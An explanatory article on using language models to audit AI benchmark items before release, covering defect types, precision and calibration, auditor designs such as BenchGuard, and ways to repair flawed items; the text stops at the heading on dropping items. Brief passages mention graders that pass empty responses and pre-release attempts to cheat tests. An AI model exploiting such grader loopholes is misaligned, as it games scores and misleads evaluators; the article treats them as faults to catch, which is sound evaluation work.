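# Using language models to check benchmark items before release: reliability, confidence scores and triage thresholds

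## What an audit of a benchmark item has to decide

A benchmark for AI systems is a fixed collection of tasks or questions with a method for scoring the responses. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare systems. An *item* is a single task or question, with everything needed to pose and grade it. Some items are faulty because the question leaves out a fact that solvers need, the official answer is wrong, or a test rejects a correct program. A *defect* is a fault that can make an item's score wrong.

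Finding defects by hand takes experts a lot of time. MMLU alone, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Developers have therefore begun to ask a language model to check items, name any defect, propose a repair and state its confidence. A model in this role is an *auditor*, and each defect it reports is a *finding*. Developers would like to act on some findings without a person checking them first. Whether this is safe depends on how often the auditor is right and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Both depend on what counts as a sound item.

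### The four parts of an item

In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat an item as four connected parts: the instruction, the reference solution, the grader and the environment. They designed the scheme for items in which the solver writes and runs programs, so the example below is an invented item of this kind.

The instruction reads: "The file orders.csv lists a shop's orders for 2025. Write a program that prints the revenue for each month." The reference solution is a short program by the item's author, and its output counts as correct. The grader runs the solver's program and compares the printed text with the reference output. The environment is a container (an isolated, preconfigured computer system) with the data file, a version of Python, and limits on memory and running time.

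Suppose the author's program subtracts refunded orders, but the instruction doesn't mention this. A solver who adds up every order has followed the instruction but gets different totals. The instruction is *underspecified* because it leaves out something that the grader requires and that a solver could not reasonably infer.

The reference solution may be wrong. For example, if the file gives dates day first and the reference solution reads them month first, it counts an order from 3 April towards March, and only solvers that make the same mistake will match the expected output.

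A grader can reject correct responses or accept wrong ones. An *overly strict test* rejects correct responses over details the instruction never asked for. For example, a grader that compares text character by character fails a program that prints 1200.0 where the reference printed 1200.00. A *low-coverage test* checks too little. If a grader looks only at the January line, a program that gets the other eleven months wrong still passes.

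The environment may lack a library that the instruction requires, or allow too little memory to load the file. A sound item can also break after release, for example if it needs exchange rates from a website and the website changes. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this task drift.

Many defects are mismatches between two parts of an item. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks, Tu and colleagues found an instruction that named one data file, ecg_1000hz.csv, while the reference solution read another. In another item, the instruction was to list drugs in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, but the grader searched the list for the drug's ordinary name. Each part looks fine when read alone, and both items had passed several rounds of human review.

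Plain exam questions have the same parts, though some are trivial. In MMLU, the reference solution is one letter, the grader compares letters, and there is essentially no environment. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) sorts MMLU's errors into unclear questions, unclear options, questions with no correct option, questions with several correct options, and wrong answer keys. Unclear wording is a defect in the instruction, and a wrong key is a defect in the reference solution. A question with two correct options is harder to classify, because its key is defensible but the grader rejects a correct response.

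### When an item is fair

An item is fair if a competent solver could know what it requires, and if the grader passes correct responses and fails wrong ones. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) expresses nearly the same idea as two conditions. *Task validity* means that a solver can complete the task if and only if it has the capability the benchmark is meant to measure. *Outcome validity* means that the grader gives a pass if and only if the solver completed the task.

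The requirement that an item pass only correct responses is easy to forget, because nobody complains about an undeserved pass. τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, includes some deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, which the agent should recognise and refuse. Zhu and colleagues tested a trivial agent that returned empty responses, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

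Deciding whether a solver "could know" what the item requires takes more judgement. An instruction need not spell out everything. Tu and colleagues distinguish details that a solver can discover by looking, such as the column names in a data file, from choices that no inspection would reveal, such as the author's preferred statistical method. The invented item falls between the two. A solver who opens the file may see that some orders are marked as refunded and still not know whether to subtract them. An accountant would probably subtract them without being told. The verdict therefore depends on how the benchmark defines a competent solver, and an auditor without that definition will make its own assumption.

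Vague wording is not always a defect. Domain experts revising BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, added a requirement that solvers report one answer as a decimal proportion, not a percentage. The grader, a language model, already accepted both, and Tu and colleagues consider the change arguably unnecessary. An omission does harm when the grader penalizes a reasonable reading, so an auditor cannot tell from the instruction alone whether the omission is a defect.

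Difficulty is not a defect either. When even the strongest models miss the reference answer, the answer may be wrong or the question ambiguous. The item may also just be too hard for the models, as Land and Bikel (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*.

### Judging items and judging answers

Language models are more familiar in evaluation as graders of answers. A grader receives a question, a response and usually a reference answer, which it assumes is correct, and decides whether the response is correct. An auditor can't make that assumption because the reference answer is part of what the audit checks.

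The Jais Team used one model to grade free-form answers against each benchmark's official key in *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic language models. Separately, three models audited the benchmark items, and the team removed those that all three considered flawed. One item in an Arabic exam gave 15 as the number of NATO members, although the alliance now has 32. A judge that correctly follows the key will mark "32" wrong, so only an audit of the item catches the error. A model's record as a judge of answers is therefore weak evidence about its reliability as an auditor. In benchmarks like BixBench, a model grades the answers, so the auditor has to assess that model too.

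### Measuring an auditor

Suppose a developer already knows which of 1,000 items are defective and runs an auditor on all of them. The counts below are invented.

| | Auditor flags the item | Auditor does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of items that are defective before any audit (here 100 of 1,000, or 10%). *Recall*, or sensitivity, is the share of defective items that the auditor flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The *false positive rate* is the share of sound items that it flags (90 of 900, or 10%). *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are defective (80 of 170, or 47%).

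That last figure tends to surprise people. The auditor catches four defects in five and wrongly flags only one sound item in ten, yet more than half of its flags are wrong, because sound items are so much more numerous. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If *r* and *f* stay the same, precision rises to 77% at a base rate of 30% and falls to 20% at a base rate of 3%. A precision figure from one benchmark therefore does not apply to another with a different share of bad items.

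A developer who wants to skip human review of the unflagged items also needs to know what share of them are defective. In the table it is 20 of 830, or 2.4%. At a base rate of 30% it would be 8.7%. A higher base rate therefore makes it riskier to keep unflagged items, though it also makes it safer to drop flagged ones.

In practice nobody has the full table. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used a statistical method to flag suspicious labels in ten test sets, then showed the flagged labels, or a random sample of them in the largest sets, to five crowd workers each. On average 51% were real errors, so the method's precision was about one half. Its recall is unknown because the workers never checked the labels the method had not flagged. Some auditors rank items by suspicion instead of sorting them into two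 groups. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) does this and computes precision among the top *k* items, where *k* is the number that experts have time to check.

The measures can be applied to items or to individual findings, and the results can differ a good deal. For example, an auditor that reports three findings on a defective item, two of them spurious, is right about the item but wrong about most of its findings.

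*Severity* is how much harm a defect does. Tu and colleagues rate it from critical, for a task that is impossible or fundamentally broken, to low, for minor issues and edge cases. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) uses three grades: 2 for a fault that makes the task unsolvable, 1 for one that enough domain expertise can overcome, and 0 for no fault. Severity is separate from confidence, since an auditor may be certain of a trivial fault but unsure whether a serious one exists.

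*Calibration* is how closely an auditor's stated confidence matches how often it is right. An auditor that attaches a confidence of 0.9 to fifty findings is well calibrated at that level if forty-five hold up, and overconfident if only thirty do. Good calibration is not enough on its own, because an auditor that gave every item in the table a 10% chance of being defective would be perfectly calibrated but would not separate any bad item from a good one. Tu and colleagues' auditor uses its own confidence score to sort findings into "confirmed", "likely" and "possible", and they warn that these labels are not calibrated probabilities.

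### How common defects are

Early studies suggested low base rates of error. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten test sets of images, text and audio, a lower bound because some labels were not checked. The rates ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a huge collection of quick drawings. Gema and colleagues had 14 experts re-examine 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of the whole exam contains errors. The rate varied widely by subject, and 57% of the sampled virology questions were faulty.

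Audits of more complex benchmarks in 2026 report far higher rates of flawed items. Wang and colleagues found major issues in about a quarter of the tasks they audited across 168 benchmarks, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the programming tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. The revision in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 66% of the same 731 tasks. Some of the difference must come from repairs to tasks that were imperfect but usable, so a base rate means little unless the audit specifies how severe a flaw must be to count.

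### Why check before release

Mistakes in a benchmark are hard to undo after release. Truong and colleagues note that developers rarely revise a public benchmark, and by then people have drawn conclusions from the scores. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, are invalid. Among the models compared, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-last on the original version to second place on the corrected one.

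Rankings do not always move that much. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting or removing the bad labels in two image benchmarks did not change the order of models. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for AI agents, some agents moved by up to three places, but the new ranking stayed close to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.958). Scores from before and after a repair are still not comparable, and the team had to run 19 agents on both versions to learn what had changed.

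Errors also spread between benchmarks, because human labelling is expensive and developers often build new benchmarks from old ones, copying the official answers along with the questions. Land and Bikel traced reasoning errors from GSM8K and wrong answer keys from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, into later benchmarks, sometimes into many generated variants of one bad item. Correcting the original does not correct the copies, but a check before release can catch an error before it is copied. The audit in *CodeAssay* (2026), a code-generation benchmark, found at least one defect in 87 of 138 tasks, after which the developers dropped three as unfixable and repaired the others.

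An early check can't catch every defect. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, model-assisted auditing and attempts to cheat its tests before release, but Buchanan and colleagues still found defects in 28 tasks. Task drift affected 43% of those tasks, and no one could have predicted all of that drift from the original files.

### Why authors overlook their own defects

The person who knows an item best is poorly placed to notice what it leaves out. Tu and colleagues explain this by *solution fixation* and the *curse of knowledge*. Solution fixation, from a 1991 study of designers by David Jansson and Steven Smith, is the tendency to stick to a solution one already has in mind. The curse of knowledge, which Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber described in 1989, is the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when judging what a less informed person would do. Whoever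 wrote the shop item has subtracted refunds from the start and no longer sees that as a choice. Wang and colleagues similarly observe that experts who contribute tasks take critical context for granted and leave gaps they cannot see.

In one BixBench item, for example, the instruction concerned all genes whose activity differed significantly between groups, but the reference program dropped two samples, KL3 and WL3, that the instruction never mentioned. All five models that Tu and colleagues used as auditors flagged the removal, but the experts who had re-reviewed the item did not. Tu and colleagues suspect that the program's author had a sound methodological reason for the removal, which would explain why the experts did not see it as a gap.

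They did not test this interpretation of the pattern, and it cannot account for every defect. Some errors in MMLU came from software that split exam questions wrongly while copying them from their sources. OpenAI explains that many tests in SWE-Bench Pro came from open-source projects, where programmers wrote them to confirm one particular change to the code. Those programmers were not writing benchmark items, and their tests can reject a different change that works just as well.

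## Preparing the evidence and instructions for the auditor

The people who write a benchmark item know things that its files leave out. An auditor has only the files, and someone has to tell it what counts as a defect. Two published designs show how developers can supply the files and that definition. BenchGuard (Tu and colleagues) puts an item's files into one long prompt and asks for all the findings in a single reply. Auto Benchmark Audit (Wang and colleagues) uses two AI agents, which are models that can run commands and act on the results. One agent collects the files and the other inspects them.

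### Collecting the files

BenchGuard takes one folder per item. The folder should contain the instruction and the tests, and ideally also the reference solution and the files that define the environment. The program joins the text files in a fixed order and numbers the lines of the reference solution and the grader so that the model can cite specific lines. Without a reference solution, BenchGuard can still compare the instruction with the tests, but it cannot check whether the expected answer is right.

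Few existing benchmarks come in that layout. In Auto Benchmark Audit, the collecting agent downloads the code and data, works out what counts as an item, and writes a script that produces one record per item. Each record contains the instruction, the reference answer, paths to the grader and other large files, and a handover note. The note gives the location of the scoring code and lists every image or document the question depends on, and the inspecting agent must open each file on that list. A developer who audits unreleased items already knows where everything is, but the list is still worth making because the auditor cannot check a question about an image it hasn't seen.

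Some faults can be found without a model's judgement. BenchGuard runs fixed checks alongside the model's review. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), which examines mathematics problems written in the proof language Lean, recommends using lightweight automatic checkers first and then a language model to find mismatches in meaning. For items that run programs, the most useful check is to build the environment and run the grader on the reference solution. Buchanan and colleagues added this step because their auditor did not reliably detect task drift. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* also confirmed that an empty submission fails every task, which guards against the undeserved passes found in τ-bench. Neither check reveals a mistake that the reference solution and the grader share.

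### One call or an investigation

BenchGuard's prompt takes the model through six phases:

1. Work out from the instruction what the solver must produce.
2. Trace the reference solution line by line and compare it with the instruction.
3. Trace the grader and ask whether it accepts every valid form of the answer.
4. Look for missing, contradictory or impossible requirements in the instruction.
5. Look for trouble in the environment, such as wrong paths or missing software.
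6. Merge duplicates, separate unrelated concerns and write the final list of findings.

Phases 2 to 5 produce only notes. The model therefore sees all its suspicions together before it decides which of them are separate defects.

The inspecting agent in Auto Benchmark Audit receives file paths and a written standard, then chooses which files to open and in what order. Wang and colleagues ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a fresh session for each item so that one audit could not influence the next. The agent can follow a grader's code into files that nobody thought to include in a prompt. It costs about 60 cents per item with Claude Opus 4.7, compared with about 12 cents for BenchGuard with the earlier Opus 4.6 on BixBench. For a benchmark of 500 items, the difference is a few hundred dollars, so for most developers the choice will depend more on how scattered the files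 are than on price.

### Naming the defect

A fixed list of defects makes findings comparable between items and between models. BenchGuard sorts defects into four categories, one for each part of an item, and 14 subcategories.

| Category | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Reference solution | Wrong method; wrong or incomplete data; output in a different format from the one requested |
| Grader | Judging model tied to one approach; check that doesn't match the instruction; valid output formats not handled; wrong numerical tolerance; no allowance for randomness |
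| Instruction | Essential detail missing; contradiction within the instruction or with another part; task impossible as written |
| Environment | Missing or conflicting software; wrong file paths; need for a network, outside service or extra time |

The list has no subcategory for low-coverage tests, though an auditor could file them as checks that don't match the instruction. It also has no place for instructions that give away the solution. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* has categories for both. Auto Benchmark Audit has only three categories (instruction, environment and evaluation) and puts wrong reference answers under evaluation. COBA, the auditing system presented in *AgentSuite*, starts from mismatches between connected parts of a task, such as the user's request and the tools.

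Buchanan and colleagues also preferred a short list of labels, each tied to a likely repair. The labels were a mismatch between instruction and grader, task drift, an environment issue, and no defect. Two strong coding assistants, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, agreed well on the main label for Terminal-Bench 2.0, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Cheaper models agreed only moderately on mismatches and environment issues (kappa of about 0.6) and poorly on drift (0.21 to 0.41).

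A model's habits affect finer labels even more. On BixBench, GPT-5.4 reported seven cases of a judging model tied to one approach, while the other four auditors reported none. Counts of findings by subcategory therefore partly reflect the auditor's habits.

Some defects fit two categories. The shop program from the invented item subtracts refunds that the instruction never mentions, so an auditor could blame either the instruction or the program. Tu and colleagues tell the model to choose the instruction unless the reference solution is wrong under every reading of it. They reason that a reference program usually implements one interpretation of a vague request. The BixBench revisions fit this view, since 21 of the 24 separate issues that experts corrected were omissions or ambiguities in the instruction. However, the rule may lead a developer to write a questionable choice into the instruction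 when changing the program would be the better repair.

### Rules that shape the findings

In the shop item, an auditor working through the parts in turn could report the missing refund rule three times: as an unclear instruction, an unexplained step in the reference solution, and a grader that expects the wrong totals. BenchGuard's *one-fix test* is meant to prevent this. If fixing one finding would also resolve another, the auditor treats them as the same defect and reports it once. Here, adding one sentence about refunds would resolve all three. Some duplicates still get through. When Wang and colleagues compared BenchGuard with Auto Benchmark Audit on ScienceAgentBench, BenchGuard produced an average of 1.64 matching findings for each known defect it caught, and Auto Benchmark Audit produced 1.40.

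Under the *split test*, two concerns need separate findings if someone could fix one while the other remained. For example, the shop grader also rejects 1200.0 where the reference printed 1200.00, and adding a sentence about refunds would not fix that. An auditor that reported both problems as one finding might suggest a repair for only one of them, and the developer could then release the item believing it was sound.

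The split test can only separate concerns that the auditor has already noticed, and auditors often report only one. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which auditors checked records of financial agents' work that each contained two true defects. The auditors reported exactly one defect in 62–100% of tasks and both in no more than 33%. The rates may differ for benchmark items, but a developer who repairs an item still has good reason to audit it again.

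Under BenchGuard's *discoverability* test, the auditor keeps a complaint about a missing detail only if a solver could not find that detail by looking. The auditor also has to consider where the solver works, because a solver inside a container can list files that someone with only the question can't see.

Auto Benchmark Audit instead has the auditor imagine giving the instruction, without the tests, to five competent developers in the field. If the tests would reject most of their solutions, the item has a defect. The auditor assigns severity 0 to a vague instruction if the expected approach is standard in the field, and to a clear task that is merely hard. One Terminal-Bench task failed this check badly. It asked for a way to control the keyboard of an emulated Windows 3.11 machine by program. The emulator offers many ways to do this, but the grader tried only one, a connection at the path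 /tmp/qemu-monitor.sock, which the instruction never mentioned.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) sets a stricter standard for coding tasks. Its auditor looks only for overly strict tests and checks whether every reasonable correct solution would pass. It lists each requirement in the tests, determines whether the instruction or an established convention covers it, and describes a correct solution that would break each requirement that neither covers. If four in five developers would happen to choose the form that a test demands, this auditor should still flag the item, while Auto Benchmark Audit would report a minor issue at most. Defect rates from two audits may therefore not be comparable if the audits used different standards.

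BenchGuard also labels each finding as a *bug* or a *warning*. A bug is a concrete, verifiable error, such as a line of code that contradicts the instruction. A warning is a concern that the auditor cannot prove, and it is the default label when the auditor cannot show that a score would be wrong. In a trial audit of 200 ProgramBench tasks, which ask solvers to rebuild programs from scratch, BenchGuard reported 26 bugs and 88 warnings.

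The label helps a reviewer decide what to read first, but it doesn't keep the auditor from raising weak complaints. Tu and colleagues sorted 272 BixBench findings that matched none of the experts' revisions, and 112 were objections to the grading with no demonstrated effect on a score. The label can also understate real harm. The missing refund rule is an omission, so an auditor might call it a warning even though it changes the expected totals. For an underspecified instruction, the auditor can do better than a label by naming a reasonable answer that the grader would reject.

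Finally, each finding has to cite its evidence. BenchGuard requires the file, the line numbers and the relevant text, and Auto Benchmark Audit requires file paths with notes. Citations make findings quick to check: Tu and colleagues went through those 272 in less than an hour. A cited finding can still be wrong. In one item from Toolathlon, a benchmark of office-style tasks, solvers had to fill in sources for a list of AI models, preferring official sources. Auto Benchmark Audit cited the exact lines where the answer key accepted only a private user's copy of one model, but the human reviewer disagreed with the finding.

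*Veritas* (2026), a system for building and checking graders, adds a stage for such cases in which a second agent receives only the finding and the grader's source code and tries to refute the finding. For some findings, the system also runs a counterexample through the grader. A wrong answer that passes, or a correct one that fails, is much stronger evidence than a quotation from the code.

### A finding for the wrong input file

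One ScienceAgentBench item names ecg_1000hz.csv, but its reference solution reads another file. Tu and colleagues class this as a critical fault in the instruction and recommend naming the file that the benchmark supplies. The record below applies the rules above to this case, in BenchGuard's format. Its subcategory, wording, line numbers and confidence are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
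| Category | Instruction |
| Subcategory | Contradiction with another part |
| Severity | Critical |
| Finding type | Bug |
| Title | Instruction names the wrong input file |
| Description | The instruction directs the solver to ecg_1000hz.csv. The reference solution reads a different file, so a solver who follows the instruction cannot reproduce the expected output. |
| Evidence | Instruction, line 4: the name ecg_1000hz.csv. Reference solution, line 11: the command that opens the other file. |
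| Recommendation | Replace the file name in the instruction with the name of the supplied file. |
| Confidence | 0.95 |

An auditor might also have reported a bad file path in the environment or the wrong data in the reference solution, but the one-fix test reduces these to a single finding because correcting the name resolves them all. The discoverability test does not rule out this finding. A solver could find a missing name by listing the folder, but this instruction points to the wrong data. The finding counts as a bug because two cited lines contradict each other, which a reviewer can confirm in seconds. The confidence entry is the model's own estimate, so someone has to test it before using it to skip review.

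### The effect of detailed instructions

Prompts this long take effort to write, and Aggarwal and Hu tested whether the detail helps. They replaced their full instructions with one paragraph that named four scores without defining them, and ran both versions on 138 coding tasks. Two models reviewed each task, and the system flagged it only if both classified its tests as too strict. With the short prompt, recall fell from 81% to 72% and the false positive rate rose from 3% to 6%.

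The short prompt lost seven correct flags and gained none. Running the full prompt a second time lost three and gained two, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop in recall. False positives changed by only two tasks, which is too few to interpret. Nearly all the lost recall came from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which fell from 88% to 77%, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell only from 83% to 81%. Some models evidently depend on the definitions more than others. The experiment removed all the detail at once, so it cannot show which rule's removal lowered recall.

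### Item files alone, or solvers' attempts as well

Extra evidence can reveal a defect or mislead the auditor. Even the reference solution can mislead, because an auditor that has read it may take its choices for granted, much as the item's author does. Aggarwal and Hu therefore withheld it. When they added it as an experiment, recall rose from 81% to 87% and false positives from 3% to 5%, differences too small to measure reliably on 138 tasks. The two models also agreed more often, which was a clearer effect. The reference solution therefore seems optional for finding overly strict tests, but an auditor that has to check the solution itself needs to see it.

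Solvers' attempts show how solvers understood the instruction and what the grader did with the result. BenchGuard can add a solver's program to the prompt, with a warning that the solver may be wrong. On ScienceAgentBench, where Tu and colleagues supplied full programs, this raised Opus 4.6's exact recall (the share of known defects for which a finding identifies the same root cause) from 83.3% to 91.7%. On BixBench they supplied only short summaries of the solvers' work, and the results were mixed.

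| Auditor | Change with full programs, ScienceAgentBench (12 known defects) | Change with short summaries, BixBench (24 known defects) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +1 | −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +3 | +2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | −1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | +1 | +5 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that the value of attempts depends on how much detail they contain. That is plausible, since a summary can leave out the line where a solver's reading differed from the author's. But the benchmark changed along with the form of the evidence, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The numbers are also small, with Opus improving by a single defect on ScienceAgentBench. BenchGuard's own audits had also supplied the list of known defects. The full programs look helpful because no auditor did worse with them, but the average gain is modest because three of the five auditors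 gained at most one defect.

Wang and colleagues compared audits of files alone with audits that also used records of solvers' attempts and the test output on eight benchmarks. With the added evidence, the share of tasks found to have a major issue rose by an average of 8.5 percentage points, and the share with only minor issues fell by 2.4 points. Of the major issues found with the added evidence, the audit of files alone had also rated an average of 53% as major, ranging from 29% to 63% across benchmarks.

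Wang and colleagues take that overlap as support for auditing files alone. The overlap also means that auditing files alone missed or underrated nearly half of the major issues found with attempts. Some of the gap may be random variation between runs, and some of the additional issues may be false. Reviewers did confirm 92% of a sample of 25 major issues found with attempts, but all 25 came from SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened set of coding tasks, and auditing files alone would have revealed some of them.

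Seeing a solver's failed attempt could also bias the auditor toward finding fault with the task. If that explained the extra flags, they would fall almost entirely on tasks that the solver failed. But Wang and colleagues found that the auditor also flagged many tasks that solvers had passed, and on some benchmarks it flagged more of these than it did from files alone. This bias therefore cannot explain all the extra flags, though a failed attempt could still affect close calls.

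In the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* audits, the two methods flagged mostly different tasks, so neither could have replaced the other. An audit of the files flagged 161 of 731 tasks. A second audit, which examined runs by four agent setups on every task, flagged 54, of which 39 were new. In one of the tasks, two of the setups followed the instruction and reported an application's name as Sample.app, but the test expected Sample because the reference solution removed the extension. The second audit looked only for correct work that the grader had rejected, so it could not find low-coverage tests or leaked solutions.

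Published benchmarks often come with thousands of recorded attempts, but before release the developer has to produce them in a pilot run. It makes sense to audit the files and repair obvious faults first, to avoid spending money on broken items. The pilot should include strong agents, because they reach faults that weaker agents don't. The developer should keep the agents' full programs and the grader's output for passes as well as failures, since an undeserved pass is often the only visible sign of a low-coverage test.

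## Choosing the repair

A developer can usually fix a confirmed defect in more than one way. In the shop item, where the instruction never mentions refunds, the developer could add a sentence about them, remove the subtraction from the reference solution, or make the grader accept both totals. Each edit would remove the mismatch but produce a different item. The first would test whether a solver can apply a stated rule, the second would require a simpler sum, and the third would no longer test how the solver treats refunds.

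### From defect to repair

The type of defect suggests where to start.

| Defect | Usual repair | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified or contradictory instruction | State the missing requirement or correct the text | The new text gives away a decision the item should test |
| Overly strict test | Accept every response that the instruction allows | Wrong responses pass too |
| Low-coverage test | Add checks | The new checks enforce something the instruction never asked for |
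| Wrong reference solution | Correct it and recompute the expected output | The grader still contains the old output |
| Faulty environment | Install software, correct paths, raise limits, or store a copy of outside data | The change breaks the reference solution |
| Any defect with no repair that keeps the item's purpose | Drop the item | The benchmark loses its hardest material |

When either the instruction or the reference solution could be at fault, BenchGuard attributes the fault to the instruction, so the default repair is to clarify the text. The experts who revised BixBench mostly did this too, changing only the wording in 13 of the 17 questions they revised. In the other four, they also changed the answer. One of these, about genetic variants, had not said which variants to count, and restricting it to coding variants meant revising the answer.

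Clarification can also make an item easier. Another BixBench revision added an instruction to account for sex when testing which genes differ in activity between two groups. A careful analyst might have done this without being told, and the revised question no longer tests whether solvers would.

BenchGuard's rule suits tasks with reference programs better than plain exam questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Among the mathematics questions that did not pass their first check, over 92% had a valid problem statement, but about 37% had a wrong answer. Rewording such questions would usually be the wrong repair. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, attribute 65% of the major issues in their mathematics benchmarks to the instruction. The two studies used different benchmarks and different reviewers,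 and a model may detect a vague sentence more easily than a wrong answer to a problem it cannot solve.

The rule also doesn't cover conflicts between the instruction and the grader. OpenAI found a SWE-Bench Pro task whose instruction shows one space before a table-of-contents entry, while the tests require two. Correcting either one would work, because the number of spaces is unimportant. Other conflicts are harder to classify. When engineers and AI agents separately reviewed flagged SWE-Bench Pro tasks, their labels overlapped in 74% of cases. In the rest, the two reviews could have led to different repairs.

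### SMILES strings or drug names

One ScienceAgentBench item asks for an ordered list of drugs as SMILES strings, but its grader checks for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so a solver who follows the instruction fails. BenchGuard assigns this defect to the grader, which suggests changing the grader.

The same molecule can have several valid SMILES strings, so a grader that accepts them would have to compare structures instead of text. The item would then test whether the solver can write the drugs' structures correctly as well as put them in the right order. If the developer instead changes the instruction to ask for names, the existing grader works, and a solver who orders the drugs correctly no longer fails over notation. Changing the instruction is simpler and seems better if the order is the scientific result of interest, while changing the grader is better if the benchmark should also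 test chemical notation.

In *D3-Gym*, Moussa, Li and colleagues (2026) chose the second option. Their team, which included several of ScienceAgentBench's creators, produced ScienceAgentBench-Verified by repairing the 12 defects that BenchGuard had found. They edited the instructions for nine tasks and the reference program or its stored results for the other three.

In eight of the 12 tasks, Moussa and colleagues edited the part that BenchGuard had categorized as faulty. The drug list was one of the four exceptions. In another, the reference program computed a different statistic from the one requested. BenchGuard classed this as a fault in the program, but the team corrected the name of the statistic in the instruction. In a third, BenchGuard attributed a wrong grouping in the analysis to the instruction, and the team updated the reference side. The category is a reasonable first guess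 at what to repair, but it doesn't show whether the instruction or the reference side matches what the task's author wanted to test.

### A format rule that the grader did not need

Experts restricted the answer to one BixBench question to decimal proportions. The question asked for the difference in median "treeness" between fungi and animals. Treeness is a property of evolutionary trees, expressed as a proportion. The grading model already accepted percentages as well as decimals.

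If the developer leaves the grader as it is, a solver who answers with a percentage now breaks the instruction but still passes, a small mismatch that didn't exist before the edit. If the developer makes the grader enforce the rule, a solver with the right biology can fail because of how the answer is formatted, so the item partly measures attention to formatting. The grader might become stricter even if the developer doesn't edit it, if it reads the revised question along with the response.

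The experts' edit has some justification, because a difference of "5%" could mean a gap of 0.05 between the two medians or that one median is 5% larger than the other. If that was the concern, a better repair would be to ask for the absolute difference between the medians and accept it in either form. If the concern was only the format, the question needed no repair, which is the view Tu and colleagues take.

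### Loosening and extending graders

*SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a separate revision from *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, mainly targets overly strict tests. Aggarwal and Hu report that its developers collected 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them. In 75 of these, the tests enforced strings, types, orderings or boundary behaviour that the task had not specified. The 102 tasks are about 14% of the benchmark, far fewer than *SWE-Bench Pro V2* changed. Because the revision started from public reports, it could only fix defects that someone had already noticed.

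Aggarwal and Hu tested whether a model can make this kind of repair itself. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the tests of 108 SWE-bench Verified tasks that their auditor had flagged as too strict, along with the instruction, the reference solution and the auditor's explanation. The model could loosen only what the instruction left open. For example, it could replace an exact error message with a check on the type of error, or a fixed order with a comparison that ignores order. It could also decline. After each edit, a program checked that the new tests

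- still rejected the unrepaired code,
- accepted the reference solution, and
- accepted submissions that had passed the original tests.

The model declined to edit 15 of the 108 tasks. For the other 93, it produced an edit that passed all three checks, almost always on the first attempt. Of 2,186 submissions that had failed on the 108 tasks, 61% passed after the edits.

A weaker test passes more submissions whether or not the original was unfair. Aggarwal and Hu therefore ran a control that made the model loosen one requirement in each of 79 tasks that the auditor had considered sound. The edits passed all three checks in 76 tasks, and 29% of the previously failed submissions then passed. Most of those passes came from five tasks. In four of the five, the submissions that Aggarwal and Hu inspected had fixed the reported problem but missed a related case that the removed requirement covered.

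The higher rate on flagged tasks supports the auditor's diagnosis. But the checks also accepted 76 edits to tests that probably needed no change, so passing the checks is weak evidence that a repair is right.

A repair can fail even when the diagnosis is correct. In one flagged task, the instruction was to make the code checker pylint stop storing data in a hidden folder in the user's home directory and follow a convention that puts it under ~/.local/share. The test required the cache directory instead, so it rejected solutions that followed the instruction. The repaired test accepts almost any absolute path that contains "pylint" and is outside the old location. A program that stored its data in /tmp/pylint would pass, although nothing in the instruction supports that location. A tighter repair would accept only the location in the instruction and the one in the reference solution.

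Adding tests to extend low coverage carries the opposite risk, of making the grader too strict. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, produces extra tests that the reference solution passes but that some attempts accepted by the official tests fail. Such a test may expose an undeserved pass, or it may enforce a choice that the instruction never mentioned. *TestJack* treats a requirement as ambiguous if the instruction doesn't state it and most models that passed the official tests skip it. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, have underspecified instructions. Extra tests for ambiguous requirements show where the instruction needs another sentence and don't count against the attempts. The rule may mislabel a requirement as ambiguous if the models share a blind spot and skip something a competent programmer would have inferred.

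### Dropping an item

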